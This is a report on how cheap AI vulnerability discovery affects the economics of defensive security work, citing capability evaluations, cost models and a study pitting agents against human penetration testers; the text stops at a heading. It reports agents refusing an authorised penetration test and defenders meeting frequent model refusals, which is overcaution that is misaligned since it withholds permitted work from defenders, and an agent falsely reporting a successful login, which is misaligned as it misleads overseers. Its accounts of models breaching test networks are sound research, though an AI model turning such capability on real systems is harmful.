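# How cheap AI vulnerability discovery is changing the market for defensive security work

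## Who finds software flaws for a living, and how AI made it cheap

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an intruder could exploit to break its security. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities, and many people are paid to find them before criminals and hostile states do. Penetration testers break into clients' systems with permission and report the weaknesses. Bug bounty hunters report flaws to companies that offer rewards. Other staff check the reports, decide which ones matter, write the fixes and watch networks for intruders. Until about 2025, finding vulnerabilities was the hard part, and doing it well took years of experience. AI systems now do a good deal of it, at prices from under a dollar to a few hundred dollars a task.

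### From suspicion to installed fix

Suppose thousands of companies build the same small open-source library into their products to read image files, and the library mishandles one kind of damaged file. The person who notices something odd in the code might be an engineer at one of those companies, a consultant running a penetration test (a paid, authorised and time-limited attempt to break into a client's systems), or an outsider hoping for a reward. At first the finder has only a candidate report, which is a suspicion that nobody has confirmed.

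The report goes to whoever looks after the code. In open source this is the maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer. At a software company it is a product security team, though staff at a bounty platform may filter the reports first. The recipient then does triage, which means working out whether the flaw is real, new and urgent. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), an analysis of what bugs cost to find and fix, lists what a maintainer may have to do during triage: reconstruct unfamiliar code, work out whether an outsider controls the input, check which versions have the problem, and reproduce or reject the finder's evidence. A false alarm can take up much of the time that a real flaw does.

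A report that passes review becomes a validated finding. People may still dispute its severity, and they usually settle the dispute with an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Defenders use exploits mostly to prove that one flaw deserves attention before the others.

Remediation comes next. A developer writes a patch, tests that it does not break products that rely on the old behaviour, and publishes a new version. Each company that uses the library must then add the new version to its own product, and its customers are protected only once they test and install the update. Large organisations typically need 30 to 60 days for a patching cycle, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a briefing from the team that helps defend the EU's institutions against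 cyberattack. During those weeks, security operations staff watch the organisation's network for signs that somebody is already using the flaw.

### Who pays for the work

Each group in this chain had its own way of earning money before AI, and most still earn it that way.

| Group | Part in the chain | Who pays, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| In-house security engineers and developers | Review the company's own code, confirm reports, write and test patches | The software company, by salary |
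| Consultancies | Sell penetration tests, and red-team exercises in which specialists imitate a real attacker to test whether the client notices and responds | The client, usually at a day rate for each consultant |
| Bounty hunters | Search any target whose owner has a standing offer of payment | The target's owner, for each valid bug |
| Bounty platforms | Host those offers and often filter the reports | The companies that make the offers, through fees |
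| Maintainers | Triage, patch and release open-source software | Often nobody; sometimes an employer or a foundation |
| Security operations staff | Watch for intrusions and respond to them | The defending organisation, by salary or through a monitoring contract |

These arrangements differ in who bears the risk of a fruitless search. Salaried engineers and consultants on day rates earn the same whether or not they find a flaw. Bounty hunters earn nothing if they find nothing, and usually nothing if somebody else reported the flaw sooner. Cheap automated searching therefore threatens bounty income most directly, because it increases the number of competitors who could report a flaw first.

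Specialist finders are also a small part of the security workforce. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* lists the eight security roles that employers in the G7 countries advertise most. They include security engineers (18% of security postings), general cybersecurity engineers and analysts (16%), security operations analysts (12%) and application security engineers, who secure a company's own software (7%). Penetration testers are not among the eight. Some of them work under other job titles, but most people in security do work other than looking for unknown flaws.

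Payments at the top of the market were still large. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, as Pesoli and colleagues note. Brokers who buy exploits for governments paid far more for a single item. In 2024, one broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit unknown to Apple. Brokers pay this much for exclusive and reliable access to a target, which is a different product from a bug report.

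### Why skilled discovery was scarce

Experience was one constraint on finding software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, grades its security exercises by the background a human would need to complete them, and its "expert" grade corresponds to ten or more years in the field. Success was also uncertain. Pesoli and colleagues describe teams that spend months without finding a suitable bug, find one that cannot support a working exploit, or build an exploit that the target's other protections block.

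Weak incentives made the shortage worse. CERT-EU argues that for decades many software vendors put new features ahead of careful review, while users bore most of the cost of the flaws nobody had looked for. This left many old vulnerabilities in code that few skilled people had reason to read closely, which helps explain why cheap AI searches found so many so quickly.

### Automated discovery before and after language models

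Automation in this field is decades old. Static analysis tools read code without running it and flag suspicious patterns. Fuzzing tools run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and record the crashes. A fuzzer called AFL made this practical by steering new inputs towards parts of the program that earlier ones had not reached. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would send the program down a given path. These tools made some kinds of flaw much cheaper to find, above all memory-handling errors, which crashes can reveal. They helped less with logic errors, such as a system that lets the wrong customer approve a payment, because nothing crashes and the tools have no record of what the designers intended. Even when a tool did find a crash, turning it into a working exploit took much more work, so expert work stayed expensive.

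Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, changed this once developers began to run them as agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop with other software. It reads code, guesses at a flaw, writes and runs a test, and uses the result to choose its next step. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level security tasks half the time on average by the end of 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In August 2025 seven teams competed in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. CERT-EU reports that their systems found 54 vulnerabilities across 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task, and that the teams disclosed 18 real flaws. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, topped the US ranking on the bounty platform HackerOne in the first half of that year.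 It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, of which programme owners had confirmed and resolved 130.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in code decades old. Pesoli and colleagues class these as candidates because people had not yet confirmed most of them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access for defensive work only to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The model improved on its predecessors more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. CERT-EU reports that in several hundred attempts on known flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with two for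 Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later fixed hundreds of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. HackerOne suspended submissions to one of its bounty programmes because of the volume of AI-generated reports.

People often quote the cost figures from that announcement without their context. A thousand runs of the model on one target cost less than $20,000 in total and yielded several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most about $417 to $833 in computing, if "several dozen" means between 24 and 48. The run that found the most publicised flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. These figures exclude the time people spent checking the results.

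Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and both models then beat that trend by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

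### What models can do in late 2026

The newest official evaluation, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), resembles a penetration test. It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers tried to make it secure and planted no deliberate way in. The earlier network, which Mythos Preview had been the first to defeat, in April, was small and weakly defended. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of their target on Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If an expert costs an employer $100 to $250 an hour, as Pesoli and colleagues assume, $168 buys about 40 minutes to an hour and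 40 minutes of human work.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block such requests in public use. No security staff were watching the network or responding to the intrusion, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks are also larger and messier, and most depend on cloud services that the simulation left out. The result is strong evidence that a model can find its own way through an unfamiliar and reasonably well-built network, but it provides little evidence about how a model would fare against a company whose staff are paying attention.

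Real software and hardware are harder targets. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, has them look for unknown flaws in real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

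Safeguards give ordinary customers less capability than these scores suggest, and they hamper defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met frequent refusals from leading models by August 2026, when OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately, largely escape such controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them in July 2026 were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. *Open-weight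 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later report by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months.

The gap was much wider for finished exploits. When AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In 2026 the security firm Forescout ran less demanding tests on 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. All of them could complete basic vulnerability research and half could produce a working exploit unaided, Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reported. A year earlier, 55% of the models tested had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed the exploit tasks.

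### What "commoditized" means

Finding software flaws becomes a commodity when it is cheap, widely available and much the same from any supplier. Candidate reports now come close to meeting that definition. According to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, AISLE gave eight models a flaw that Anthropic had showcased as a Mythos Preview find, and all eight detected it, including a very small open-weight model. AISLE concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system. The test is also weaker than it looks because, as Pesoli and colleagues note in general terms, most of the search is over once someone knows which flaw to look for and where. Recognising a flaw on request is now a commodity, but better models are still better at finding one unprompted among millions of lines of code,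 even though that has also become cheap.

Reliable exploit chains, which combine several flaws to get past a well-defended target, remain scarcer. Pesoli and colleagues expect them to keep selling at a separate, much higher price. Of the prices that are still high, this one looks the least likely to last, given how far exploit-writing advanced between April and December 2026.

Judgement about business risk is harder to buy by the task. Whether a flaw matters depends on what the system is for, what data it holds and how much an hour of downtime would cost, and much of that information is not in the code.

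AI can draft repairs, but finished repairs are still scarce because somebody must check that each patch does not introduce a new fault, and thousands of separate organisations must install it. CERT-EU, for example, has built a pipeline that writes a patch for each flaw it confirms and can submit the change for review. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, observes that checking alerts and deploying patches are hard to speed up because they require coordination across teams and care about side effects. Attackers don't have to worry about side effects and need only one exploit that works.

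### Growth or hollowing out

Defender capacity is the volume of flaws and attacks that defenders can find, check, repair and respond to in a given time. By some measures it is growing fast. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a speech that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the speech at the start of November, when officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely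 available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

Capacity can also hollow out, meaning that present output holds up while the supply of future experts, or of defenders outside rich organisations, shrinks. Many specialists learned their trade by doing the routine searching that is now cheapest to automate, and the maintainers who receive the extra reports are often volunteers. Growth and hollowing out can happen together. A large software company may repair more flaws than ever in the same year that consultancies stop hiring trainees and small hospitals fall further behind on updates. Whether capacity grows or hollows out overall depends a good deal on whether the money saved on searching goes into repair and training or leaves the security budget.

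## What economic models predict

When a machine takes over part of a job, the number of people who do that job can fall or rise. Economists explain which happens mainly through substitution, complementarity and the elasticity of demand. Applied to security, these ideas suggest that cheap discovery will reduce the labour needed to find each vulnerability, but the total amount of work may or may not shrink.

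### Substitution, complementarity and elasticity

Substitution means that a machine does work a person used to do. Suppose a penetration test takes 40 hours, 30 of them spent searching for vulnerabilities, and software takes over the searching. The test now needs 10 hours of labour. If clients buy the same number of tests, consultants lose three quarters of their paid hours.

Two tasks are complements when doing more of one makes the other more valuable. Finding a flaw improves security only once a developer repairs it, so a surge of cheap findings increases the need for people who can check and repair them. Tasks within a single job can also be complements. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides fixed time among several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well, and pay can rise because the remaining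 tasks now limit the quality of the product. A tester who no longer runs routine scans might spend longer working out how several small flaws combine into a serious one.

Workers gain from AI vulnerability discovery only if they also do the tasks that remain, as many salaried security engineers do. When a bounty hunter only sells findings, the extra value goes to whoever checks the reports and fixes the flaws.

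Elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price of a security test halves and clients buy three times as many, they spend more in total, and testers may have more work even though each test needs less of it. If clients buy only a few more tests, testers have less work. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) found both outcomes in two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first created jobs because demand was highly elastic. Later, buyers had about as much as they wanted, and further automation eliminated jobs.

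As security testing gets cheaper, buyers could spend either less or more on it. A company that buys one test a year to satisfy a customer may keep the saving, while a company that could never afford to test its smaller products may start doing so. Each genuine vulnerability found also gives the software's owner a repair to make, so demand for repair work can grow even if nobody chooses to buy more of it.

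### The cost of one accepted fix

Pesoli and colleagues built a cost model that separates the search from everything that follows it. Their formula for the cost of one fix that a maintainer accepts is:

C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

The formula divides the total cost of a search campaign by the number of genuine flaws it finds. The right-hand column below works through it with invented numbers, assuming everyone's time costs $100 an hour.

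| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| C_G | Generation: the computing and tools that produce candidate reports | 1,000 candidates × $10 = $10,000 |
| C_V | Validation: confirming and reproducing candidates and removing duplicates | 1,000 candidates × 1 hour × $100 = $100,000 |
| C_R | Remediation packaging: preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for each genuine flaw | With C_T, 100 flaws × 8 hours × $100 = $80,000 |
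| C_T | Triage: the recipient's work of prioritising, reviewing and releasing each fix | Included in the $80,000 above |
| N_c | The number of candidate reports | 1,000 |
| π_s | The share of candidates that are genuine vulnerabilities | 10% |

Triage has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because deciding whether a flaw is real counts as validation. Pesoli and colleagues also assign a cost to proving how much damage a flaw could do, but they leave it out of this formula because not every fix needs that proof.

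In the invented example, the campaign costs $190,000 and produces 100 fixes, or $1,900 per fix. People work 1,800 hours, with 1,000 spent on validation and 800 on repair and triage. In the next table, one or two assumptions change at a time.

| Assumptions | Cost per fix | Fixes | Total human hours | Hours per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,900 | 100 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Generation costs 90% less | $1,810 | 100 | 1,800 | 18 |
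| Generation at its original price, 50% of candidates genuine | $1,020 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 50% genuine, validation takes 0.1 hour and repair with triage takes 1 hour | $140 | 500 | 600 | 1.2 |

Making the search 90% cheaper lowers the cost of a fix by less than 5% and saves no human time. Raising the share of genuine candidates to half has a much larger effect. It cuts the cost of each fix by almost half, but nearly triples the total workload because 400 more flaws need repair. In the last row, where AI also speeds up checking and repair, the workload falls to a third of its starting level.

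Who keeps the work depends on which of those two steps AI speeds up. When half the candidates are genuine, speeding up only validation would still leave people with 4,100 hours of work, nearly all of it repair and triage. Speeding up only repair and triage would leave them with 1,500 hours, two thirds of it validation.

At 1.2 hours per fix, an organisation would need 1,500 fixes, 15 times the original number, to keep people busy for the original 1,800 hours. Each fix would cost about one fourteenth as much as before, so total spending would have to rise slightly, from $190,000 to $210,000. For that to happen, demand would need an elasticity just above one, and the software would have to contain 1,500 flaws worth fixing.

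Cheaper search can make fixes more expensive. If another model costs $1 per candidate but only 5% of its reports are genuine, the cost per fix rises from the starting $1,900 to $2,820 because people spend more time rejecting false alarms. Pesoli and colleagues raise this possibility for open-weight models, which cost little to run but can lead to higher checking costs.

There is little real data on the cost of checking vulnerability reports. Pesoli and colleagues use an early 2026 campaign in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports on Firefox. Mozilla accepted 22 of them, about 20%, as vulnerabilities. If checking a report takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, as they assume, it costs between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Nobody has published the hours Mozilla spent, so the range shows only that checking can plausibly cost as much as searching,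 or more.

The formula also adds together costs that different people bear. An outsider who runs a model and submits unvalidated candidates covers the cost of generating them, while the maintainer has to validate them, often unpaid and in the evenings. In the hypothetical baseline, maintainers who do all the human work spend 18 hours per fix. If finders validate their reports first, maintainers spend eight. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies that depend on open-source software to validate findings and draft patches before reporting anything, and they propose measuring success by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

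They state that their equations do not cover supply, demand, price elasticity or how market prices are set. The 5,000 hours in the third row are therefore work that somebody would need to do. Employers might hire people to do it, pay overtime or leave the flaws unrepaired.

### One human check for several automated steps

The fall from 5,000 hours to 600 may not be gradual. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a series of steps in which a firm can pass AI output directly from one step to the next. A person checks only the chain's final output. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra check, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid an extra handover.

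Automating a whole security process is worthwhile only when AI is reliable at every step. Suppose AI must find a flaw, reproduce it, write a patch and test the patch. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and failures are independent, it completes all four steps 41% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 81% of the time. While reliability is low, firms keep people at every stage, and a slightly better model changes little. Once reliability passes a certain level, firms reorganise the whole process, and their demand for labour can change abruptly. If security teams stay the same size while AI improves, that is therefore weak evidence that they will remain that size.

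Firms can also combine jobs when they reorganise. Handing work from one specialist to another takes time, so a firm that automates the middle of a process might replace several specialists with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the whole process. In security, one person could end up doing the work of the tester, the person who confirms reports and the developer who writes patches.

Demirer and colleagues found that, across many occupations, the steps people already give to AI tend to sit next to each other in a workflow, which supports the idea. This evidence is indirect because a language model supplied the order of the steps, and the evidence does not show how abruptly firms reorganise. Security may also fit the theory poorly, because the theory assumes that checking the final output takes the same effort however many steps AI performed. Pesoli and colleagues point out that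 a reviewer can study one security patch by hand for side effects, but that a hundred patches become hard to understand.

### When findings arrive faster than repairs

If AI speeds up discovery but not repair, the extra findings have to wait. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation's repairs as a queue. Findings that need action arrive at a rate of θ × k × λ × U, where U is the number of hidden flaws, λ is the rate at which people would find each one without AI, k is the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, and θ is the share of discoveries that need action. The backlog stays under control as long as this rate is below μ, the number of flaws the organisation can repair in the same period.

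The largest speed-up an organisation can absorb is therefore μ / (θ × λ × U). Suppose a team can repair 40 flaws a month and now receives 10. It can cope with discovery up to four times as fast. At five times the current rate, 50 flaws arrive each month and the backlog grows by 10. In Faghani's model, an overloaded team also prioritises badly, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones.

The number of hidden flaws also changes, as searches uncover old ones and developers add new ones with every release. Faster discovery should therefore bring a temporary surge in work as AI finds flaws that have accumulated for decades. After that, the workload should depend mainly on how quickly developers introduce new flaws. The resulting employment boom would resemble those in Bessen's industries, ending once few old flaws remain. An employer who expects the surge to pass may prefer contractors and automation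 to permanent staff.

Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which break-ins could spread from one to another. The paper's abstract suggests that dividing up a network can limit the spread more than faster repair does when the network depends on a few central systems. But in the paper's figures, increasing repair capacity reduced risk more. With discovery eight times as fast, the risk index was 0.657 when repair capacity was doubled, 0.828 when connections between systems were weakened by 60%, and 0.623 when both were done. The inputs are all synthetic, so the results don't describe any real company. Repair capacity is also fixed in the model, so employers cannot respond to a backlog by hiring.

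Project Glasswing provided a first real test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Vulnerability disclosures by the firms with access rose about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month over an earlier average of 29. A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June.

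Repairs did not slow down measurably. Mosk timed how long companies took to release fixes for flaws that one outside coordinator, the Zero Day Initiative, had reported to them. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. For the organisations that package Linux for users, the median time to ship a fix stayed at one day.

These results cover only flaws that companies had already fixed and disclosed, so they are weaker evidence against an overloaded queue than they seem. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. There may therefore be a queue of undisclosed flaws that outsiders cannot see. The firms with access also include some of the richest software companies, so their ability to keep up is little evidence that a project with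 two volunteers could do the same.

### A bounty game with attackers in it

In bounty programmes, outsiders race to report flaws before attackers exploit them. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, studied how this race changes when platforms defend themselves against low-quality AI reports. Platforms have begun to require working demonstrations or refundable deposits, among other rules. Each rule takes time or money from honest researchers but places no burden on attackers, who never submit reports.

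The model extends an earlier game by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, and it runs in three steps. A software vendor first posts a bounty for severe flaws. Expert researchers then compare what they can expect to earn with the cost of taking part, and they join until the last one just breaks even. Finally, the researchers and ten attackers each decide how hard to search. Whoever reaches a flaw first gets the bounty or the criminal gain. The vendor's cost has three parts:

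Vendor's cost = damage from flaws that attackers reach first + bounties + (β × researchers' total search effort)

The symbol β stands for the triage burden that each unit of search effort creates. It combines the number of reports researchers send with the cost of processing each one.

Oyama and colleagues raised the cost of taking part by 36%, from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's units, and left the bounty unchanged. The pool of experts fell from 25.81 to 8.79. (The model treats the pool as a continuous quantity, so it can be fractional.) With fewer rivals, each remaining expert searched about 17% harder, but the experts' total effort still fell by 60%, so attackers found more flaws before the experts did.

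Whether the vendor gains depends on β. If reports cost nothing to process (β = 0), the rules raise the vendor's cost by 1.18, or about 9%, because the extra damage outweighs the saving on bounties. But the smaller pool also reduces the triage bill by roughly 5.6 × β, so the rules help the vendor when β is above about 0.211. The more damage a successful attack would cause, the higher this threshold is and the more likely the rules are to hurt the vendor.

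By contrast, a vendor that keeps resetting its bounty never gains from the stricter rules at the model's standard settings, whatever its triage burden, because it can reduce the number of reports by offering less money. With β at 0.20, the vendor responds to the rules by raising its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. It keeps 42% of its researchers, yet its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Once β passes about 0.30, the best bounty is so low that no experts join, and the programme effectively closes.

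In the model, a platform that tracks success per researcher would see an improvement even as the software became less safe. When the bounty stays fixed, each remaining expert has fewer rivals, so their chance of being first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

These results have serious limits. The model contains no spam, so it leaves out the main benefit the rules are supposed to bring, and it assumes that every report costs the same to process. A company cannot work out its own β from its records, because they do not show how much searching went into each report. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND in which two parties independently found the same flaw less than 1% of the time within 90 days, though about 40% of the time over 14 years. If researchers and attackers mostly look for different flaws,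 losing researchers does less harm. The model is therefore better evidence that blunt rules can backfire than that the rules of any particular programme are backfiring.

The result for vendors that reset their bounties also depends on how researchers respond to money. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Google roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024. They measured the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the average reward.

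| Type of flaw | Elasticity of supply | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Google's most sensitive systems | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Flaws in reports of exceptional quality | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| All flaws of high or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

Higher rewards had the most effect at the very top, although the intervals are wide and a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. They redirected some of Google's existing researchers towards harder targets and attracted a small group of highly productive newcomers, some of whom may have come from other companies' programmes, but the number of new researchers each month did not rise. A vendor that pays more may therefore rebuild its own pool by drawing researchers from competitors, without adding to the total number of experts. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 3,800 programme-months on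 HackerOne, which found that higher bounties brought the typical programme little extra supply. Both datasets predate the recent AI tools.

Movement between targets mattered a great deal in 2026, because outside researchers whom AI replaced at some companies found work at others. Oyama and colleagues model one vendor on one platform, but Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers across the whole industry, none of whom had access to Mythos Preview. He estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The chance that a researcher received credit for at least one flaw in a given month did not change.

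This is less reassuring than it sounds because Mosk counted credited flaws, not income, and smaller companies may pay less or nothing. The researchers also moved to code that the strongest model had not yet searched. Less of that code will remain as other developers' models catch up with Mythos Preview and access spreads. Competition from new entrants was already growing, too. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024.

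### Wages, training and new experts

Wages barely appear in these models of security work. Pesoli and colleagues assume a fixed hourly cost. If 5,000 hours of work suddenly require the same few developers, their pay should rise, and so should the cost of each fix. Higher pay might then attract more people to repair work or lead companies to automate it sooner.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why. If a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do may earn more. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, so employment may rise while pay falls. Both could happen in penetration testing, where automated scanning removes routine work and automated exploit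 writing replaces one of the rarest skills. A forecast of job numbers alone would therefore miss changes in testers' pay.

The models have an even larger gap in how they treat the supply of experts. In the bounty game, a researcher joins as soon as the expected payoff covers the cost, so if a platform dropped its rules, the pool would immediately go back from 8.79 experts to 25.81. Real experts who have left for other careers may not return, and their replacements need years of practice. Demirer and colleagues include the cost of acquiring skills, but workers in their model start out identical, train for a job after the firm has designed it, and never become experts by first doing a simpler version of the work.

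*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theory paper on whether hiding code makes it safer, predicts that AI will increase the number of people who look for flaws, but leaves the effect on their incentives to future work. More searchers now does not guarantee more experts later. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that if AI does all the basic scanning, report sorting and log analysis, the industry eliminates the work that trains its future senior staff. Economists' models of apprenticeship address this problem, but the cost formula does not include it. Between the last two rows of the worked example, validation falls from 1,000 hours to 100. The formula treats the 900-hour difference as a pure saving, even if beginners would have spent that time learning to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

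## Controlled tests of AI agents against human testers

The economic models depend on numbers that only tests can supply, such as how many AI reports are genuine and how much more people find with AI. To learn whether an agent can replace a tester, researchers have to give agents and professionals the same target. To learn whether AI makes testers more productive, they have to give it to some testers and withhold it from similar ones. They have to repeat that second comparison at different levels of experience to learn whether novices or experts gain more. Most studies do only one of these three comparisons well.

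### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

The first comparison of AI agents and human testers on a working organisation's systems dates from December 2025. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. They recruited the professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations. Seven of the ten had found publicly catalogued flaws in other software, and one ran a penetration-testing firm. Each received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and about ten hours to work.

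The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model assigns tasks to other models, which can investigate several machines at once. A separate checking stage tries to reproduce each suspected flaw before ARTEMIS submits it. They ran two configurations, one that used GPT-5 throughout and one that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

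Every valid submission earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit. Submissions that confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points from their score instead of gaining the full amount. A critical flaw rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation scored 14 points with a working exploit and 10.4 without one. This scoring rewards technical skill more than a client would, since clients usually care most about the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

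| Entrant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a research agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

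The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone. The overall winner would have dropped to fourth. The software around the model mattered a great deal. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task, and a third stalled early and found nothing.

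The agents were less reliable than the people. The professionals made 71 submissions, of which 69 were valid. ARTEMIS had two of its 11 submissions rejected in the mixed version and five of 11 in the GPT-5 version, despite its checking stage. In one case it reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

Graphical interfaces caused a more serious failure for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control tool that runs in a web browser. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the tool, reported some minor configuration faults in it and moved on. Working through text commands did help ARTEMIS once, when both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its outdated login page.

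The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. This suggests that ARTEMIS had the technical skill to exploit the flaws and missed them mainly because it was poor at choosing which leads to pursue.

The test was shorter and easier than a commercial penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Ten people are also too few for a reliable statistical comparison. The result shows that a late-2025 agent could outperform most of a small group of competent professionals at finding flaws when time was limited and nobody was defending the network.

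### What $18 an hour leaves out

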